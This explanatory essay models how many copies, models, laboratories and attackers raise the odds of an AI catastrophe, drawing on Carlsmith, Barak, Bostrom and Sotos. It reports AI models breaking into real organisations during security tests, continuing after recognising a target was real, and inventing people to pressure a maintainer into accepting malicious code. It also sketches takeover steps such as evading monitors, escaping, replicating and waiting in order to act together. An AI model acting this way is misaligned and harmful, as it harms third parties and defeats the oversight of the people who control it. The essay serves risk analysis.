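# How many copies, models and attackers change the probability of an AI catastrophe

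## How small chances add up over many attempts

Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction or humanity permanently losing control over its future. Sceptics often answer that too many things would have to go right, for the AI or for whoever is using it, before anything so extreme could happen. Both are claims about probability, and which is closer to the truth depends partly on how many attempts there will be.

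*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) names a rogue misaligned AI and misuse by a terrorist group as two especially salient routes to an AI catastrophe. Misalignment means an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains why this could be worse than an ordinary malfunction. Power is useful for almost any objective, so a system that plans well and has the wrong objective would have a reason to gain power over people and to resist their efforts to take it back. Misuse means a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance to attack a power grid or make a pathogen, and the system may be doing exactly what its user wants.

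A model is one set of weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the system responds to any input. The weights are a file, so their owner can run them on many computers at once, and each running process is a copy (or instance) of the model. A run is one task or session that a copy carries out, such as answering a question or working for several hours to repair a program. An attempt is one course of action that would end in catastrophe if every step succeeded. A run need not include an attempt, so a laboratory could have five models, a hundred thousand copies and millions of runs a day, but no attempts.

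### From one attempt to many

An attempt with several steps is a conjunctive chain, meaning that every step must succeed for the outcome to occur. The per-attempt probability, p, is the product of the steps' conditional probabilities, where each is the probability that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps have succeeded.

A copy that pursues takeover might have to complete six steps: evade its monitors, get out of the computer that hosts it, set itself up elsewhere, acquire money or computing power, gain control of some critical system, and hold on while people try to shut it down. If, for illustration, each step has a 30% chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded, the probability p that the copy completes all six is 0.3⁶ = 0.000729, or about one in 1,372.

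Now let there be n attempts. The easiest way to find the chance that at least one succeeds is to work out the chance that all of them fail. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and whatever remains is the probability of at least one success:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a probability p of 0.000729 of succeeding and the number of attempts n is 1,000, the chance that every attempt fails is about 48%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 52%.

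When p is small there is a handier version. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is then very close to −p, so (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), where e is about 2.718. The probability of at least one success becomes roughly

1 − e^(−np)

In the example, the exact formula and the approximation both give 51.8%. The approximation is less accurate when p is large (two attempts at 30% each have a 51% chance of at least one success, but the approximation gives 45%), though with so few attempts the exact formula is easy to use. The approximation is useful because it depends only on the product of n and p, so doubling the number of attempts has the same effect as doubling the chance of success on each.

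It also gives the number of attempts needed for even odds. Setting e^(−np) equal to one half gives np ≈ 0.69, so the chance of at least one success reaches 50% at about 0.69/p attempts, or about 950 for the six-step chain. With a one-in-1,372 chance per attempt, the probability of at least one success in 1,372 attempts is about 63%, though people sometimes suppose that success is certain by then.

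Repeated attempts can make up for a long chain of steps, but the number of attempts needed rises exponentially with the number of steps that are really uncertain. Under the rule, each further step with a 30% chance of success multiplies the number of attempts needed for even odds by a little over three. Going from six such steps to twelve raises it from 950 to about 1.3 million.

The result depends heavily on making each step's probability conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Carlsmith warns that people who estimate chains struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and so treat the steps as less correlated than they are. In the example, a copy that has already evaded its monitors and escaped its host computer is evidently quite capable, so 30% may be too low for the later steps. If the last four steps each have a probability of 60%, p rises sixteenfold to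 about 1.2%, and the chance of at least one success reaches 50% after only 59 attempts.

Developers of language models, the AI systems that produce text, test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries and then release it to a public that sends billions. A behaviour that appears once in 100,000 queries has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000, but is almost certain to appear in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied this gap in several Anthropic models. They generated large numbers of queries designed to extract instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured how likely each query was to produce a particular harmful answer. They then combined these probabilities using a version of the formula above that lets the probability differ between queries. For simulated deployments of up to 500,000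 queries, they found that the overall chance of a harmful answer could be high even when no single query was likely to produce one.

That is good evidence that small chances of this kind exist and add up, but it covers only the step of producing harmful text, and much more is needed to make a weapon. The attempts are also independent because the software draws each answer separately, whereas copies and attackers acting in the world have much more in common.

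### At least one success, or the number of successes

The formula gives the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. This is the right quantity when the first success is irreversible, as with human extinction, because there can't be a second.

Most harms, however, can happen more than once. A society can repair the damage from a serious cyberattack and later suffer another, so it needs to know how many to expect. The expected number of successes is np, the average count over many imagined repetitions of the same period. For the six-step chain, the two quantities are as follows.

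| Attempts | Probability of at least one success | Expected number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.0007 |
| 100 | 7.0% | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 52% | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 7.3 |

When np, the expected number of successes, is small, it nearly equals the probability of at least one success, and either can be used in place of the other. They diverge as np approaches 1, because the probability cannot exceed 100% and the expected number has no limit. The difference matters when deciding whether a safeguard is worth adopting. If a safeguard halves p, the chance that each attempt succeeds, then over 10,000 attempts the expected number of successes falls from 7.3 to 3.6. That is a large benefit if each success is a damaging but survivable attack. But the probability of at least one success falls only from 99.9% to 97.4%, so the safeguard by itself does very little to prevent an irreversible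 catastrophe.

Analysts of misuse tend to work with the expected number of successful attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) combines how often each attacker tries in a year, the chance of success at each required step, and the damage from each successful attack. Its companion paper on hacking, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), assumes that every step of an attack either succeeds or fails, and acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. Reconnaissance, for example, arguably cannot fail outright, but how well it is done changes the chances of success at every later step.

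### The long chain as a reason for doubt

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, set out the sceptical argument in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team asked whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. They judged that even a launch of every nuclear weapon would probably leave survivors, but that engineered pathogens or very potent greenhouse gases might not. An AI pursuing any of these plans would fail unless it had all four of the following: the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep going after the humans who maintained it were gone.

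*The bullseye framework*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar point about a takeover scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI catastrophe. It counts "four or five different wildly difficult steps" in the scenario, including the invention of microscopic factories.

An event that requires many steps can still be likely. The forum post *AI doom is not only disjunctive* gives the example of an event that needs ten things to happen, each with a probability of 99%, which has about a 90% chance. An event's probability depends on how likely each step is, not just on how many there are. Vermeer puts no numbers on his four requirements, and he thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI that meets all of them, perhaps without intending to.

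Repeated attempts can make a catastrophe likely even if every step is hard. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* distinguishes disasters that need several conditions to hold together from those that any one of several conditions would cause, and notes that real disasters can mix the two. Repeated attempts are such a mixture, because every step within an attempt must succeed but only one attempt has to. A sceptic who has shown that one attempt would probably fail has therefore not shown that a thousand would probably all fail.

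Many attempts don't always make an unlikely event likely, because n attempts can raise its probability at most n-fold. *The bullseye framework* describes one hypothetical future in which each AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of being capable of world domination. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one of a thousand AIs is capable of it is about one in a million.

Carlsmith estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, which he put at 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. The first premise is that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform people at important tasks. A later one is that some of these systems seek power in harmful ways, and the last is that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. The product is about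 5%, though in 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He observes that one company's decision to deploy one system may add very little risk, but that small risks can accumulate over time and across many actors. Having more actors also makes it more likely that at least one is careless. He cautions that the safety of different systems may be correlated.

Carlsmith's 5% is not a suitable value for p in the formula, because his premises describe the whole world over half a century. The fourth is that *some* deployed systems will seek power in damaging ways, and the fifth is that their power-seeking will, *in aggregate*, disempower humanity. His probabilities already include the effect of repetition, so scaling them up by the number of companies or copies would count it twice. Repetition is a reply to a sceptic's small probability only if that probability is for a single attempt.

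Campaigners use a shorter form of the argument. PauseAI's *Why an AI takeover could be very likely* argues that if a superintelligence exists, some instance of it will attempt a takeover, that the attempt is likely to succeed, and that the result will be permanent. The large number of instances supports only the claim that one of them will try. The claim that the attempt would succeed needs separate support, and the conclusion depends mostly on that claim.

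The same reasoning applies to misuse, with people in place of copies. Any one would-be terrorist or hacker will probably fail at some step, but there may be many of them, and each can try more than once. AI may raise p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, by improving an attacker's chances at a given step. It may also raise n, the number of attempts, by letting people attack who previously could not. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* considers unskilled attackers who could not carry out a certain kind of attack before AI, so the number of attackers and their attempts per year both start at zero. A percentage increase can't describe a rise from zero, so someone has to estimate the new number of attempts directly.

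### What the formula assumes

The step from "one attempt would probably fail" to "one of a thousand would probably succeed" depends on four assumptions.

1. Every attempt has the same p. A state's hacking unit and a lone amateur plainly do not have the same chance of success.
2. The value of p is known. Six steps at 20% each instead of 30% would bring the 52% in the example down to 6%, and few people could say with confidence which figure is closer for a step that nobody has yet observed.
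3. The attempts are independent. Copies of one model share their weights, so a step that turns on what training put there, such as whether the model has harmful goals at all, comes out the same way for every copy.
4. A failure changes nothing. A failed attempt that people notice may lead them to tighten their defences, as *The bullseye framework* expects, and it may equally teach the next attacker what to avoid.

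## Counting attempts in a misaligned AI takeover: copies, models and laboratories

Running more copies of a model makes a takeover more likely only through steps whose outcomes can differ between runs. If the model has no harmful goals, running it a million times will not lead to a takeover driven by such goals. Anyone counting possible attempts by misaligned AI therefore has to separate out the shared steps, which have a single outcome for many attempts.

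Laboratories train their models in similar ways. If those methods tend to give very capable models harmful goals, most laboratories will have the problem; otherwise, most will avoid it. Carlsmith gives the difficulty of alignment as one reason the safety of different systems might be correlated even if their developers never coordinate.

Other factors are the same for every model at one laboratory, such as how well the laboratory secures its computers, how closely it monitors its models, and how willing its managers are to release a model they have doubts about. All copies of one model share its goals and abilities.

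The rest varies from run to run. Carlsmith allows for systems that behave well on almost every input and seek power only on a few, so one copy may receive one of those few inputs while thousands of others never do. One copy may also find a flaw in the computer that hosts it, or do something suspicious when the person checking its work is tired.

More attempts may share a step than first appears. If all of a laboratory's computers have the same flaw, whether escape is possible depends on the laboratory, even though escaping from a computer seems like something each copy must do for itself.

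### The probability of takeover when attempts share steps

A formula for this needs three probabilities. Let w be the probability that current training methods yield dangerous goals at all. The methods either do or don't, so w expresses how likely someone thinks it is that they do. Let g be the probability that any one model has dangerous goals if the methods can produce them. Finally, let q be the probability that one run of such a model ends in a successful takeover, which includes the chance that the run makes an attempt in the first place. With m models and n runs of each, the probability of at least one successful takeover is

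P = w · [1 − (1 − g · (1 − (1 − q)^n))^m]

Suppose, purely for illustration, that w and g are both 0.2, q is one in 10,000, and each of ten models carries out 100,000 runs. The calculation goes from the inside outwards:

1. A model with dangerous goals has ten expected successes in 100,000 runs, so it is almost certain to succeed at least once.
2. If the methods are dangerous, each model therefore has about a 20% chance of taking over, which is just the chance that it has dangerous goals.
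3. The chance that at least one of ten such models takes over is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.
4. Multiplying by w, the 20% chance that the methods are dangerous, gives about 18%.

Treating all million runs as independent would give a very different answer. Each run would have the same overall probability of success as before, 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/10,000, or four in a million, but the probability that at least one succeeds would be 98%.

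| Runs per model | Models | Probability of takeover with shared steps | Probability if all runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 14.8% | 33% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 17.9% | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 17.9% | over 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 4.0% | 33% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 20.0% | over 99.99% |

The two calculations nearly agree when there are few runs, but the gap between them grows with the number of runs. With ten models, extra runs can raise the probability to at most 17.9%. Adding models can raise it further, up to a limit of w, which is 20%, regardless of the number of runs.

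Both calculations give the same expected number of successes, four in a million runs. With independent runs, most imagined repetitions of the period contain a few successes each, while with shared steps, 82% contain none and the other 18% contain about 22 on average. A permanent takeover can happen only once, so the extra successes in that 18% do not add to the risk.

The formula shows that the number of runs is relevant to some doubts about AI takeover but not others. A sceptic who thinks AI systems are unlikely to have dangerous goals is giving a low value to w or g, and even millions of runs do not address that doubt. If the sceptic instead accepts that some systems may have such goals, but thinks any copy that acted on them would almost certainly fail, they are giving a low value to q, and the number of runs matters very much.

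It also affects which safeguards are most valuable. In the example, halving w reduces the total from 18% to 9%, but halving q, the chance that a run succeeds, leaves it at almost 18%. Better monitoring and security would have to cut q a hundredfold to bring the total down to 3.5%. A good security measure might well do that, so these safeguards are still worth pursuing, but modest improvements would achieve very little against so many runs.

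The formula has no separate term for laboratories, and adding one can lower the total. Suppose that g, the 20% chance that a model has dangerous goals, is the product of a 40% chance that its laboratory is careless and a 50% chance that a model from a careless laboratory has dangerous goals. Ten models from ten laboratories still give a total of 18%. Ten models from two laboratories, five from each, give 12.5%, because the five models' chances of having dangerous goals all depend on whether the same laboratory is careless.

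The limit of w applies only while the field keeps the same methods, because new methods might be dangerous where the old ones were not. A commenter on Barak (2025), *A Non-Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares successive generations of AI to a repeated game that humanity can lose only once. If each of five generations had an independent 18% chance of a takeover, the chance of at least one takeover would be 63%. But new methods usually build on old ones, so the chances are unlikely to be independent, and developers may learn how to lower them.

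### Why Carlsmith's estimate can't be multiplied by the number of copies

Carlsmith's six premises, whose probabilities multiply to about 5%, can be divided in the same way. The first three are claims about the whole field: capable AI becomes feasible, people have strong incentives to build it, and aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. His probabilities for these three multiply to 21%, which corresponds to w. Its closeness to the 20% in the example is a coincidence.

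His fourth and fifth premises, on harmful power-seeking by some systems and its total effect, correspond to the expression in square brackets and have a combined probability of 26%. He explains his figure for the fourth partly by citing the large number of actors in the world and how much they differ in caution, so that figure already reflects the number of actors. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes closely related claims and likewise requires only that *some* capable, misaligned systems seek power.

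Putting his 5% into the formula for independent attempts with 100 copies would give over 99%, but that would count the copies twice. Someone who expects far more copies than he imagined in 2021 can legitimately raise the probabilities of the fourth and fifth premises. But even if both went up to 100%, the other four would limit the total to about 20%, roughly four times his original figure. A higher estimate would require either a different view of the field-wide premises or a route to catastrophe outside his argument, and he says that such routes exist. He was also far from certain about the premises, and when he tried low and high values for them, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

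### When copies act together

Many copies of a model could be dangerous even if they made few takeover attempts. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the developer can use the same hardware to run many copies. Suppose a model could do anything a person can do through a computer, and the hardware used to train it could run several hundred million copies for a year. The copies would equal between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money, rent more hardware, and run more copies.

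If all these copies wanted to disempower humanity, they would have little reason to try one at a time. People who want to overthrow a government mostly avoid small, hopeless uprisings and wait until enough of them can act together. The copies might also wait, gaining numbers and responsibilities by behaving well. Several competing companies would not necessarily create a balance of power, because their systems could side with each other against people.

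This scenario has only one attempt, and the several hundred million copies are its workforce. Their number raises the probability p that the attempt succeeds but leaves the number of attempts n at one. If the copies of a single dangerous model had an even chance of succeeding together, the overall probability in the earlier example would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 2%, compared with 4% when the same model made 100,000 separate attempts. A forecaster can count the same copies as a workforce, which raises p, or as separate attempts, which raises n, but not as both.

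More copies could also help an AI with one step of a takeover attempt, which is surviving efforts to delete it. Carlsmith points out that a system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers might be very hard to eradicate. If people had a 99% chance of finding and deleting each copy, independently of the others, they would have only a 37% chance of deleting all of 100 copies, and almost no chance of deleting all of 1,000. The earlier steps, including the escape itself, would be no easier.

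Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as a single entity that strikes when it is strong enough. If there are multiple copies of a system, and multiple companies with similar systems, some copies might be caught even if each correctly calculates whether an escape is worth trying. The one exception he mentions is a system for which being caught is infinitely bad, but such a system would never try to escape.

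He argues that repeated attempts also raise the chance that people detect a failure. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of success and a one-in-100 chance of detection. The chance of at least one detection reaches 50% after 69 attempts, while the chance of at least one success takes about 6,900 attempts to reach 50%. If detection is in fact more likely than success, many separate attempts will probably give people much evidence before one succeeds. How much that evidence helps depends on how people respond to it.

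Barak accepts that AI systems deeply integrated into the world's infrastructure could cause damage up to the level of human extinction if they all turned malicious at once. But he doubts that they would act as one unit. He expects many systems, from different companies and with different abilities, and he thinks researchers can measure any tendency to collude and track it over time. One respondent asks him to suppose that all the scheming systems are perfectly allied, so that each would be equally content to take over itself or let a later system do it. Each system would then have a reason to wait, and fewer isolated attempts would come to light.

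The disagreement depends partly on the systems' goals. Copies with the same weights won't necessarily cooperate. If a model's goal is a particular state of the world, any copy that brings it about achieves the goal for all of them. If each copy's goal is to keep itself running or to get a high score on its own task, the copies may compete for hardware. Copies of one model seem more likely than models from different companies to share a goal of the first kind, but training could produce either kind.

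Carlsmith also describes how the power-seeking of many uncoordinated systems could add up to a catastrophe without any takeover attempt, even if no single system or decision to deploy was the cause. Each system might divert some money, or gain some influence over a company or a government, until people as a whole had lost control. The risk would then depend on how much power people had lost in total and whether they could still get it back. The probability of at least one success would not measure this risk, because no single act would be a successful takeover.

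### How the number of laboratories can change the risk

Each laboratory that trains its own models increases m, the number of models, but this alone can't raise the total above w. Having more laboratories may also change the probabilities in the formula, for instance by making each laboratory less careful.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first AI. They assumed that the AI would be so powerful that every team badly wants to finish first, and that a team can go faster by skimping on safety. They found that having more teams can increase the danger at the Nash equilibrium, where no team could gain by changing only its own choices.

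A simple race with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Each team has a skill drawn at random between 0 and 2, and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1 without knowing anyone's skill. The team with the highest skill minus caution wins. The probability that its AI is safe equals its caution, and an unsafe AI causes a disaster. Each team cares only about building a safe AI itself, so a safe AI built by a rival is worth no more to it than a disaster.

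Suppose there are k teams, all with caution s, and one of them considers cutting its caution by a small amount d.

- Its chance of winning rises by d/2, however many rivals it has. A win is worth s, the chance that the AI is safe, so the team gains s × d/2.
- It would have won one race in k anyway, and in those races its AI is now less likely to be safe by d. The team therefore loses d/k.

The gain and the loss are equal when s = 2/k, and at that point no team wants to change. With two teams, each takes full precautions. With four, each chooses a caution of 0.5. With ten, each chooses 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80% whichever team wins. Adding teams doesn't change what a team gains by cutting corners, but it reduces the loss, because the team would have won fewer races safely without doing so.

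Less hostility between the teams would also make them more careful. If each team valued a rival's safe AI half as much as its own, the equilibrium would be s = 4/k, so even four teams would take full precautions. The same would happen if skill ranged from 0 to 4, because cutting corners would then affect who won less. *Racing to the Precipice* similarly finds that hostility can increase the danger, and that the danger is greatest when taking risks counts for more than skill. More surprisingly, it also finds that the danger rises when teams know more about each other.

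In the nested formula, a race of this kind would raise g, the chance that each model has dangerous goals, for every laboratory in it. A new entrant could therefore increase the risk from other laboratories' models.

Whether real laboratories behave like this is an empirical question. Carlsmith notes that pharmaceutical companies also gain a lot by being first to market, yet they have not all abandoned safety, possibly because of regulation, legal liability and customer demands. But he thinks laboratories that spend less on safety may improve their systems faster, which would leave the least careful developers with the most powerful AI. The more responsible developers may also have more money and better staff, however, which would counteract this effect.

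More laboratories can raise the risk even if none of them is racing and all of them mean well. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people could each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges separately whether the action would be good. Because only one of them has to go ahead, the outcome depends on whoever views the action most favourably, and that person is more likely than the others to be mistaken.

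Suppose that several laboratories have each developed the same dangerous kind of model, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its model is safe to release. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 41% with five laboratories and 65% with ten. Carlsmith compares this effect to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction tends to be someone who has overestimated what the item is worth.

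The five laboratories could largely avoid the curse by agreeing to release the model only if most of them judged it safe. At least three would then have to make the mistake, which would cut the chance of a release from 41% to 0.9%. But if they all relied on the same misleading test, they would tend to be wrong together, so extra laboratories would add less risk and a vote would reduce the risk by less.

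More laboratories might also reduce the risk. A misaligned system in a world with many developers would face other powerful systems, and Carlsmith expects some of them to help people detect and resist it. In the formula, this would lower q, the chance that a run succeeds. But some of the other systems might also be misaligned, and he allows that they could cooperate with it.

### How often AI systems have taken unauthorised actions

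Nobody has observed an AI takeover attempt, so nobody has measured q. In the summer of 2026, however, two organisations published counts of something much milder, runs in which an AI system took unauthorised action against real people or computers while working on a task from its testers.

The AI company Anthropic made the first count when it reviewed its past cybersecurity tests, after models from its competitor OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Anthropic's Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said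 that they had no internet access, but a fault in the set-up meant that they did.

Anthropic groups the six runs into three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. It took passwords and other credentials, and reached a database. It came to recognise in all four runs that the company was real, but did not stop for that reason.
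- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
- In one run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

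The second count came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026, using seven models. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It found 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, spread across ten of the runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

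| What one counts | Anthropic's review | AISI's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs examined | 141,006 | 122 |
| Runs with unauthorised action | 6, or one in 23,501 | 10, or one in 12 |
| Incidents | 3, or one per 47,002 runs | 1, or one per 122 runs |
| Individual actions | no total given | 19, or one per 6.4 runs |

The AISI rate could thus be one in 122 or nearly one in six, depending on the unit. AISI warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, and that most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The best unit for the formula is the one closest to an independent attempt. Individual actions are too small, because an agent that invents three people to support one piece of code is making one attempt. Runs are better, but counting them can also overstate the number of attempts. Four of Anthropic's six runs went wrong in the same exercise, with the same model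 and the same coincidence of names.

This also affects how precisely we can estimate the rate. If Anthropic's six runs were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval would put the underlying rate between about one in 11,000 and one in 64,000. If there were only three independent events, the interval would run from about one in 16,000 to one in 228,000.

Irregular, the company that ran the faulty exercises for Anthropic, counts incidents differently again. It says the problem affected fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, and argues that disclosures arising from a single test scenario are "not materially separate incidents" (The Blaze, *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, 2026). Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different scenarios. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed break-ins during Irregular's tests. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular,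 firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company declined to say whether the same flaw had affected other clients, so the total across the industry may be higher than the published cases suggest.

AISI's rate per run is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's. Very little of this gap has to come from differences between the models, since Mythos 5 appears in both sets. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, whereas AISI counted attempts, the most serious of which failed. AISI also gave its agents open internet access and a hard task. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by exceeding the intended limits, but agents exceeded the limits in other runs too.

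The models differed a good deal within AISI's test, where conditions were more alike. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took unauthorised action in one of its 35 runs, which leaves nine of 43 (21%) for Mythos 5. AISI found no such action in the other five models' 44 combined runs. This pattern fits the assumption behind the nested formula that much of the outcome depends on the model, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. Zero in 44 is compatible with a true rate of more than 6%, and the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent of each other.

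The runs were not independent because the agents helped one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. Separate runs can therefore start to work together even when nobody has told them to. But these agents all had the same task from AISI, so they had an obvious reason to cooperate. It is much less clear that copies would cooperate to pursue a goal their developers never gave them.

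None of these rates can serve as q. Anthropic found no sign that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and AISI concluded that its agents acted to complete the challenge. The rates give some evidence about only one early step, how often a system will cross a boundary when doing so helps with its task and nothing stops it. Even this evidence may not apply to ordinary use, where the filters are on and few people ask a model to break into anything. At Anthropic's rate, a million similar test runs would produce about 43 break-ins, but correcting the fault in the set-up could prevent nearly all of them.

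## Counting attempts by human attackers who misuse AI

Human attackers don't share a set of weights, so no single training process determines whether all of them will be malicious. Any large population contains a few people who want to do great harm. In the earlier example, the probability of takeover stayed below 20% because of doubt about whether any of the AIs had dangerous goals at all. That doubt hardly arises for misuse, but it is still uncertain how many would-be attackers have the means and how far each of them would get.

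### Sotos's model of how long a civilisation lasts

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, John Sotos (2018), a physician with the California National Guard, used a model with two numbers to try to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. He suggested that civilisations develop biotechnology before they can settle other planets, and that biotechnology gives thousands or millions of individuals the power to end their civilisation.

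In his model, E is the number of actors (individuals, groups or states) able to end civilisation, and P is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year, whether deliberately or by accident. If the actors are independent, the chance that civilisation survives for y years is

(1 − P)^(E·y)

This is the earlier formula for the chance that every attempt fails, with the number of attempts replaced by the number of actors times the number of years. It gives an average lifespan of less than 1/(E·P) years and a median of about 0.7/(E·P) years.

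Suppose 10,000 actors could end civilisation and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in any year. E·P is then 0.001, so civilisation's average lifespan is just under 1,000 years and the median is 693. But the chance of disaster reaches 1% after ten years. Sotos recommends that governments plan around the time it takes to reach low thresholds like this one, and compare it with the time they would need to develop a defence.

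To estimate E, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for publications on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more publications. He uses the 180,000 as a rough guide to how many people could exploit a dangerous genetic technique if someone discovered one. His main result is a median survival time of decades to centuries, even with values of P he considers optimistic.

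That result is very sensitive to P, which nobody has measured. The formula gives these median survival times:

| Actors able to end civilisation | P of one in ten million a year | P of one in a billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 693 years | 69,300 years |
| 180,000 | 39 years | 3,850 years |
| 1,000,000 | 7 years | 693 years |

Estimating E is also harder than counting authors. Sotos includes only actors who can make or obtain the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale, and he assumes that it never fails once used. For nuclear weapons, he puts E at about two (the leaders of the United States and Russia), although basic bomb designs are fairly well known. He accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms than publish on genetic techniques.

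In the model, E therefore covers every technical step of the conjunctive chain. An AI system that supplies knowledge would add someone to E only if they already had everything else they needed.

### What happens if the number of actors grows

Shovelain and Turchin (2018) object in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe* that E and P will not stay constant. As equipment becomes cheaper, more people can afford it, so E rises. The technology also becomes more powerful, which raises P, the chance that any one user causes a catastrophe.

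Growth in E alone makes a large difference. The next table starts with the same 10,000 actors and keeps P at one in ten million.

| Years | Chance of catastrophe if E is constant | Chance if E doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| 15 | 1.5% | 41% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 95% |

Most of the risk falls within about ten years, which Shovelain and Turchin call a "dangerous decade". The starting values also matter less than in Sotos's model. In one of Shovelain and Turchin's examples, changing the initial probability tenfold moves the curve by only about five years.

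But such rapid growth can't last. The table implies that by year 20 about ten million actors would be able to end civilisation, more than six times the number of authors Sotos found. Shovelain and Turchin also acknowledge that a smaller catastrophe might halt technological progress before a larger one became possible. Their paper is a draft that still contains their queries about some of the equations, but the basic objection does not depend on those equations.

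Sotos anticipated much of this. He says constant values are unlikely in a real civilisation, and calculates that 1% annual growth in E would cut a median survival time of 600 years to about 190. He also points out that better defences could reduce E. Neither paper has evidence on whether defences or attackers will improve faster.

### Why a few destructive people may be enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered how to build a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments would struggle to keep the method secret and could hardly remove all the materials. He thinks many cities would be destroyed, because some people would use the bomb out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity.

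Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for actors who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Suppose that one person in a million is in this group. If only ten people can build a weapon that could destroy civilisation, probably none of them is in the group, but if a hundred million can, about a hundred of them are. Making such a weapon easier to build can therefore increase the number of attackers even if nobody's motives change.

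The argument assumes that states remain unable to watch everyone closely enough to stop such attacks. It also depends on how much damage each attack does. Bostrom compares two weapons, either of which five moderately skilled people could make in a year. If the weapon were a small nuclear bomb, he thinks most cities might escape. If it were a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. He notes that al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the sect behind the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

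The expected number of successes is therefore the right measure for the bomb, and the probability of at least one success for the pathogen.

Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless states become much better at preventing attacks or governing jointly. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Knowing that destructive people exist does not settle the question, because we would also need to know whether a weapon this cheap and destructive is possible.

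### SaferAI's models of cybercrime

Cyberattacks are common enough to provide some real numbers. In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published models of nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates four factors for each type:

- the number of actors
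- the number of attempts each actor makes in a year
- the probability that an attempt succeeds, which is a product of conditional probabilities for the required steps
- the harm from each success.

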